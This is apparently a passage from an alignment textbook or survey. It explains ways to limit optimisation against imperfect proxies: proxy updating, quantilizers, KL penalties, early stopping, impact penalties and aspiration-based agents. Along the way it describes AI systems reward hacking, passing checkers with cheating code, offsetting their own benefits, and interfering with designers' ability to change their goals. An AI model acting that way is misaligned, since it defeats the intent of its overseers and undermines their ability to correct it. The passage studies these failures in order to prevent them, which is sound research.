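### Updating the proxy as the agent works

Designers can also keep control by giving the agent a simple proxy and replacing it before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed a fixed proxy in their theorems on incomplete proxies, but they also analysed this arrangement. At regular intervals, the designers check the state of the world and then replace the proxy, keep it or switch the agent off.

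This does not help with an agent that may waste resources. Such an agent could destroy most of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, so the designers' safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only as much as is needed to raise the proxy.

The designers then build each proxy from the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is an attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal cost. Close to the current state, any gain in such a proxy is also a gain in true utility. True utility is guaranteed to keep rising as long as the designers replace the proxy before the most sensitive attribute outside it becomes as sensitive as those inside it.

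In the content system described earlier, true utility was the sum of four attributes whose squares could not add up to more than 100. The lowest attributes are therefore the most sensitive, so a proxy made of revenue and engagement is a good choice at first. Suppose the system pays for them by reducing diversity alone:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
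|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Guarantee ends | 4.12 | 4.12 | 7 | 19.4 |
| Proxy left in place | 5 | 1 | 7 | 18 |

Designers who stop the system at the second stage keep nearly all the possible gain, since the best attainable state is worth 20. To reach that state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep updating the proxy and also require the agent to hold constant every attribute outside it. Each proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes. In the example, the system would next trade some well-being for revenue, and repeating such trades would bring all four attributes to 5.

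Several conditions must hold. True utility must show diminishing or constant returns, costs must rise at a constant or increasing rate, and the agent must not change the world faster than the designers can respond. The agent also must not interfere with their ability to change its proxy, which is the behaviour that the off-switch game is meant to explain. The hardest condition to meet in practice is that designers must know which attributes currently matter most. In the content example, they would have to measure well-being, at least roughly, to know when to change the proxy.

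### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods assume that the agent should satisfy people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this the *preferentist* approach and reject it as a general account of what AI systems should do.

Part of their argument is about measurement. A single number for each outcome can't represent gaps in people's preferences, such as the one between the careers in law and music described earlier. Developers also ask raters narrow questions. A rater asked how well an answer follows its instructions judges it by that standard, and a reward model fitted to such judgements is unlikely to show what would be good for the user's life as a whole.

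They also argue that preferences change, so there may be no fixed target to learn. People get used to what is available to them, including in oppressive conditions, and sometimes change their tastes on purpose, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better. An assistant that optimises someone's current preferences over many years may also influence what she comes to want. The assistant could instead try to satisfy the preferences she would have if she were better informed. This helps when her preferences change because she learns something, but not when her values change without her learning anything.

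A more basic objection is that some preferences are not ones an assistant should serve, however consistent they are.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with *normative standards* for its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would aim to act as a good assistant should. Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot about a lump and hopes to hear that it is harmless. A reward model fitted to her ratings might score a reassuring answer higher, but the standard for a good medical adviser would require the chatbot to tell her to have the lump examined. Different systems would follow different standards, so nobody would have to combine everyone's preferences into a single utility function.

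This changes what designers ask people, but designers still have to turn the answers into something a machine can use. People disagree about what makes a good adviser, and a list of criteria for one can omit as much as any other proxy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using formal systems for reasoning about arguments and duties to check whether an AI system's conclusions follow from principles that people accept. They admit that people would ultimately have to judge the formal systems too, and that combining these systems with machine learning still needs considerable work.

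Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learned rewards for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how much quality or comfort is worth to them and a single number may represent their preferences well enough. They also require the system optimising that number to be limited in scope, so that a badly learned reward does only local damage.

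## Limiting how hard the agent maximises

A utility function that an agent learns from people will still contain errors, and these do the most damage when the agent searches hard for the highest score. Some researchers therefore accept an imperfect function and limit how hard the agent maximises it.

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing delivery robot might accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 75. This saves planning time because the robot can stop at the first plan that meets this threshold.

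The threshold excludes only plans with low scores. A careful plan that scores 80 passes, and so does one that scores 95 by driving through a crowd, if the designers forgot to penalise that. The robot's choice between them depends on the order in which it searches. SatisfIA, a volunteer research project on agents that do not maximise, points out that a satisficer may still maximise, since the highest-scoring plan always passes if any plan does. A satisficer could also meet the threshold by handing the task to another system that maximises.

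Satisficing gives up any utility above the threshold. If the users raise the threshold to the highest attainable score, the robot becomes an ordinary maximiser.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent designed to make extreme plans unlikely. It picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary actions. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with an agent that has to win money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

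The designers supply a *base distribution* D, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour. For the delivery robot, D could come from a record of what human couriers do. The robot ranks these actions by proxy utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the actions' probabilities under D. If *q* is 1, it imitates the couriers. As *q* approaches 0, it takes the highest-scoring action that any courier might take.

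The actions that the robot keeps have a total probability of *q* under D. Dividing by *q* makes their probabilities add up to 1, so the quantilizer's probability Q(*a*) of taking any action *a* satisfies

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*

Let *h*(*a*) be the harm from an action that the proxy does not count, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

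Σ Q(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ D(*a*)*h*(*a*)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour. If *q* is 0.01 and ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 0.001, the limit is 0.1.

Suppose the couriers' record contains three kinds of trip:

| Trip | Share of trips | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
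| Very fast, through a crowd | 0.1% | 2 | −20 |

A maximiser would always ride through the crowd. A quantilizer's results depend on *q*:

| *q* | Chance of riding through a crowd | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 10% | −1.1 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −20 |

The dangerous trips score highest on the proxy, so their probability rises by the full factor of 1/*q*. Setting *q* to 0.5 removes all the late trips at little risk, but at 0.01 the robot does worse than the couriers. The designers need to estimate how much harm ordinary behaviour does before they can choose *q* well.

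### What the bound needs from ordinary behaviour

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe even though nobody has inspected the apples. Quantilizing likewise requires a trusted distribution of mostly safe actions, and *Embedded Agency* asks where designers would get one.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the same demand more concrete by requiring that the agent be able to sample from the base distribution many times without ever producing a bad output. Nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. The natural substitute is a model trained on human actions, but it has little data on rare actions, and when *q* is small, a mistake about their frequency can matter a great deal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses a quantilizer whose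 base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. This removes the need for human data, but if most of those outcomes are terrible, the bound does not protect against them.

The bound also requires that the effects the proxy leaves out are never beneficial. Suppose half of the ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden cost of 10. The average is 0, which looks safe, but a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.5 might pick only the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended Taylor's guarantee to cover this case. If *k* is the average hidden loss in ordinary behaviour and no action has a hidden benefit above *c*, then

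true utility ≥ proxy utility − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*

where both utilities are the quantilizer's expected values. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee disappears. When hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, Carey shows that either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when the hidden effects can only be harmful. *When to use quantilization* explains why an agent can't get similar protection by maximising the proxy utility plus a bonus for ordinary actions. Such an agent would usually settle on a single action and take it every time, and if that action does great hidden harm, nothing limits the expected harm.

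The bound weakens when the agent makes a sequence of decisions. A robot that makes ten decisions in a row, each from the top 10% of ordinary choices, can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as a courier to follow a given plan. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a generalised quantilizer in decision problems with a finite number of states, so computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

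### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In the first, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, but the true score depended on how far it travelled and how long it stayed upright. A reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. In the second, a car stayed on a hill on the right instead of driving to the finish. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

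Quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learner on the true score in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the first task, with a *q* of 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited set of recordings, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is fewer than four games.

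The limit on harmful actions applies equally to useful ones. If one ordinary action in a billion would solve a hard scientific problem, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance of solving it. A contributor to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* thinks the design suits tasks such as stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough.

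Users who want better results can lower *q*, but the guarantee weakens in proportion. However, the chance that the agent itself will remove the limit is capped. If one ordinary action in a million would set up an unrestricted maximiser, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 takes such an action at most one time in 10,000.

How to train a quantilizer remains an open problem, according to a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Best-of-*n* sampling approximates one when a generative model supplies the base distribution. It makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as it was under that distribution, so the harm bound holds with *n* in place of 1/*q*. The robot would ride through a crowd 9.5% of the time if it picked the best of 100 sampled courier trips, compared with 10% for the quantilizer.

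### Staying close to a reference model

The KL penalty mentioned earlier keeps a language model close to a *reference model*, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to choose the model *π* that maximises the average over prompts *x* of

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*_ref)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y*, *π*_ref is the reference model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, developers often estimate the penalty one token at a time as

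*β* × (ln *π*(token) − ln *π*_ref(token))

If *β* is 0.1, and a token has a probability of 1% under the reference model and 10% under the trained model, the penalty for writing that token is 0.23.

The best solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Applied to the courier trips, with the proxy as the reward, this gives:

| *β* | Chance of riding through a crowd | Expected true utility |
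|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.1% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 23% | −3.8 |
| 0.1 | 98% | −19.5 |

With *β* at 0.1, the dangerous trip becomes almost 1,000 times as likely. The quantilizer limits any increase in an action's probability to a factor of 1/*q*, but the penalty sets no fixed limit, so a large enough proxy reward can outweigh it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that errors in the proxy do more damage as the penalty gets weaker.

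*GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, uses the same solution to compare two outputs. If the reference model assigns them equal probability, the proxy alone determines which one the trained model favours, and the penalty does nothing to correct the proxy's mistakes. If they have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. For example, when an automatic checker gives full marks to both a correct program and one that cheats, training doesn't make the cheating program less likely relative to the correct one.

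The penalty therefore works best when the reference model rarely cheats. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) stresses that the penalty limits how far a model moves but not in which direction. If the reference model cheats in one answer out of 1,000 and the KL divergence is at most 0.1, the trained model can cheat in up to about 4% of answers. At a divergence of 1, the limit is about 22%.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that the penalty can make a model worse. In one experiment, training was already reducing the share of cheating among the answers that the checker accepted. Raising *β* to 0.3 returned the model to its original mix of answers, which removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the general tradeoff, in which a strong penalty prevents a model from doing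 much better than a poor reference and a weak one lets it exploit a poor proxy.

Some developers already remove the penalty by setting *β* to 0. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve results. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it is riskier when a reward model or another language model does the scoring. The penalty applies only during training, so a user who can retrain the finished model can leave it out.

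Their alternative lets the model move far from the reference but steers it away from narrow peaks in the proxy. They subtract

*γ* × ‖∇J‖²

from the objective, where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J measures how sharply it changes with the model's parameters, and *γ* sets the strength of the charge. In one run, they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with a larger model as the judge. The true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew, and the new penalty prevented this. They report that it also beat the KL penalty across a range of other tasks.

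Ackermann and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards, so a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error. This fits cases where a judge overrates an answer because of one odd piece of formatting, but they acknowledge that it does not cover a proxy that is wrong over a wide area, such as one that rewards long answers everywhere.

### Stopping early

Developers can also stop optimising before the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. They might end training after a fixed number of steps or limit how many answers a best-of-*n* system compares. This doesn't require changing the objective, but somebody has to decide when to stop.

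In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the best stopping point the *hacking threshold*. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this threshold from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. They also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws the number of answers at random so that developers can adjust the optimisation pressure smoothly. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average reward.

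Average true utility can fall and then rise again as optimisation pressure increases. This makes the threshold harder to find, because developers who see the true score fall cannot be sure that they have passed the best stopping point. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that average true utility changes direction at most once for best-of-*n* and similar methods, but the theorem is too general as stated. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score is in the bottom 60%, or in the top 1% but not the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. A single answer is then good 61% of the time. The answer with the highest proxy score is good 10% of the time when chosen from ten, 90% of the time when chosen from 1,000, and almost never when chosen from 100,000. For best-of-*n*, a single peak is guaranteed if true utility itself rises and then falls once as the proxy score increases.

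Limiting the number of steps is a natural form of early stopping for coding agents. *SpecBench* reports that the gap between proxy and real scores widened as agents got more steps. It also reports hacking rates of about 70% to 84% for three models on Kernel-Bench, a set of code-optimisation tasks. A step limit may therefore narrow the gap without preventing hacking.

Stopping early gives up any real improvement that further optimisation would have brought. The limit is also easy to remove, because developers can resume training from the saved model, and users can ask for more answers or more steps.

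### Why some limit can always help

Marklund and colleagues regard reference-model penalties and early stopping as two ways to constrain an agent's capabilities. Their first theorem, discussed earlier, concerned how much information a proxy needs when an agent optimises it fully. Their third theorem, *Goldilocks' Law*, shows that a proxy with almost no information can still be useful under the right constraint.

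The agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

*λ* × E_P[proxy reward] − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ gives equal probability to each of the best policies that designers could choose without any information about the environment or their own wishes. The number *λ* is the optimisation pressure and corresponds to 1/*β* in the penalty for language models. As before, V₀ is the average result of those uninformed policies.

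The theorem states that for any K above 0, there is a proxy carrying at most K bits of information about the true reward, and some *λ* above 0, for which the agent's average result is better than V₀. The only condition is that the policies in P₀ are not always equally good, because choosing among equally good policies could not help.

When the pressure is very low, the change in true utility is approximately *λ* times the covariance between proxy and true utility under P₀, so a little pressure helps whenever the covariance is positive. In the courier example, the covariance is about 0.22, and true utility rises at first. If riding through a crowd lost the robot 1,000 points instead of 20, the covariance would be negative and even slight pressure would lower true utility.

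The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but it does not cover every proxy, provide a method for finding *λ*, or give a minimum size for the improvement. Designers would have to measure true results at several levels of pressure, which is the same problem as deciding when to stop training. Marklund and colleagues also note that constraining capabilities limits the value an AI system can produce. Without the constraint, the agent optimises the proxy fully and their first theorem applies again. Cross and colleagues, whose results on almost-correct proxies also assume unlimited optimisation, likewise recommend designs such as quantilizers over relying on training alone.

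### Charging for side effects

A penalty for straying from ordinary behaviour applies to unusual actions even when their effects are harmless. An *impact penalty* instead charges for changes to the world, including changes to attributes that nobody thought to list. A simple version is

score = proxy utility − *λ* × E[*d*(*s*, *s*₀)]

where *s* is the final state of the world, *s*₀ is a baseline state, *d* measures how different they are, and *λ* sets the price of a change. A robot with this penalty has a reason not to break a vase, even if its proxy utility doesn't mention vases.

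Designers have to choose a baseline for measuring change. SatisfIA describes a measure called *terminal state distance*, which compares the final state with the initial one. If the robot were penalised for every difference between them, it would gain by preventing changes that had nothing to do with it, such as a customer eating her dinner. Designers can avoid this by comparing the final state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

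The second baseline has a well-known failure called *offsetting*, in which the agent completes its task and then undoes the benefits. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for handing medicine to a patient. If she recovers, the robot loses 30 points for departing from the baseline, because she would have stayed ill without it. Delivering the medicine and leaving therefore scores 70. Delivering it and then taking it back might lose only 2 points, so that plan scores 98.

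A large penalty on impact can also make an agent useless. In this example, the patient's recovery adds a penalty of 30 points when *λ* is 1, and at any *λ* above 3.3 the robot stays at home instead of delivering the medicine and leaving. Setting *λ* to 0 restores the original maximiser. The distance *d* is itself a proxy for the changes people care about, and an agent that optimises against it can exploit its errors.

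### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

SatisfIA proposes *aspiration-based* agents, which don't maximise at all. Designers give the agent a target for the expected total of some quantity, and the agent tries to hit the target without going over. For example, a household robot might aim for 14 apples by the end of the week instead of as many apples as possible.

The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. If its model of the world is correct, it can meet any target between them. But the expected total can match the target even when every possible outcome is terrible. For example, an agent that has to restore Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature correct.

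The project's algorithm therefore looks for moderate actions at each step. It picks one action whose expected total is at or below the target and another whose expected total is at or above it. If these totals are different, it takes the higher one with probability

*p* = (target − lower total) / (higher total − lower total)

It then adjusts the target for the state it reaches and repeats the process. Suppose the agent can buy either no apples or one apple on each of two days, and its target is a total of one. The algorithm assigns an expected total of 0.5 to buying nothing on the first day and 1.5 to buying one, so *p* is 0.5. It chooses at random with equal odds on both days, and ends up with no apples a quarter of the time, one apple half the time, and two apples a quarter of the time. The average matches the target, but buying one apple on the first day and none on the second would have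 met it every time.

Many policies can meet the same target, so designers can add safety criteria to choose among them. SatisfIA's first attempts at such criteria failed in a version of the 14-apple example where the agent could harvest at most six apples a day. A rule meant to keep the target away from the limits of what was still possible made the agent harvest six apples on each of the first two days. A similar rule for the daily harvest made it wait four days, then harvest two apples on the fifth day and six on each of the last two. When the two rules were added together, the agent still harvested six apples on the first day. SatisfIA attributes these failures to using criteria based only on one step ahead, and is studying criteria that account for later actions.

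Designers can also replace the exact target with a range, which leaves the agent more freedom to choose a safe policy. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends this to several criteria. The agent keeps the expected totals within a target set without merging them into a single utility. For the delivery robot, the designers could specify acceptable ranges for time, electricity and noise without deciding how many minutes a quieter trip is worth. They would still have to list the criteria that matter.

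The design deliberately gives up some performance, since the agent ignores chances to do better than its target. It also needs an accurate model of the world and a hand-written decision algorithm, which rules out the single large neural networks behind most current language models.

Users can turn the agent back into a maximiser by setting the target to the highest attainable total. If they choose a range up to that total, the agent becomes a satisficer, and only its safety criteria steer it away from the most extreme plan. The agent might also meet a moderate target by getting another system to maximise something. SatisfIA suggests that a rule against maximising would have to forbid this too, but leaves the problem outside the project's current scope.
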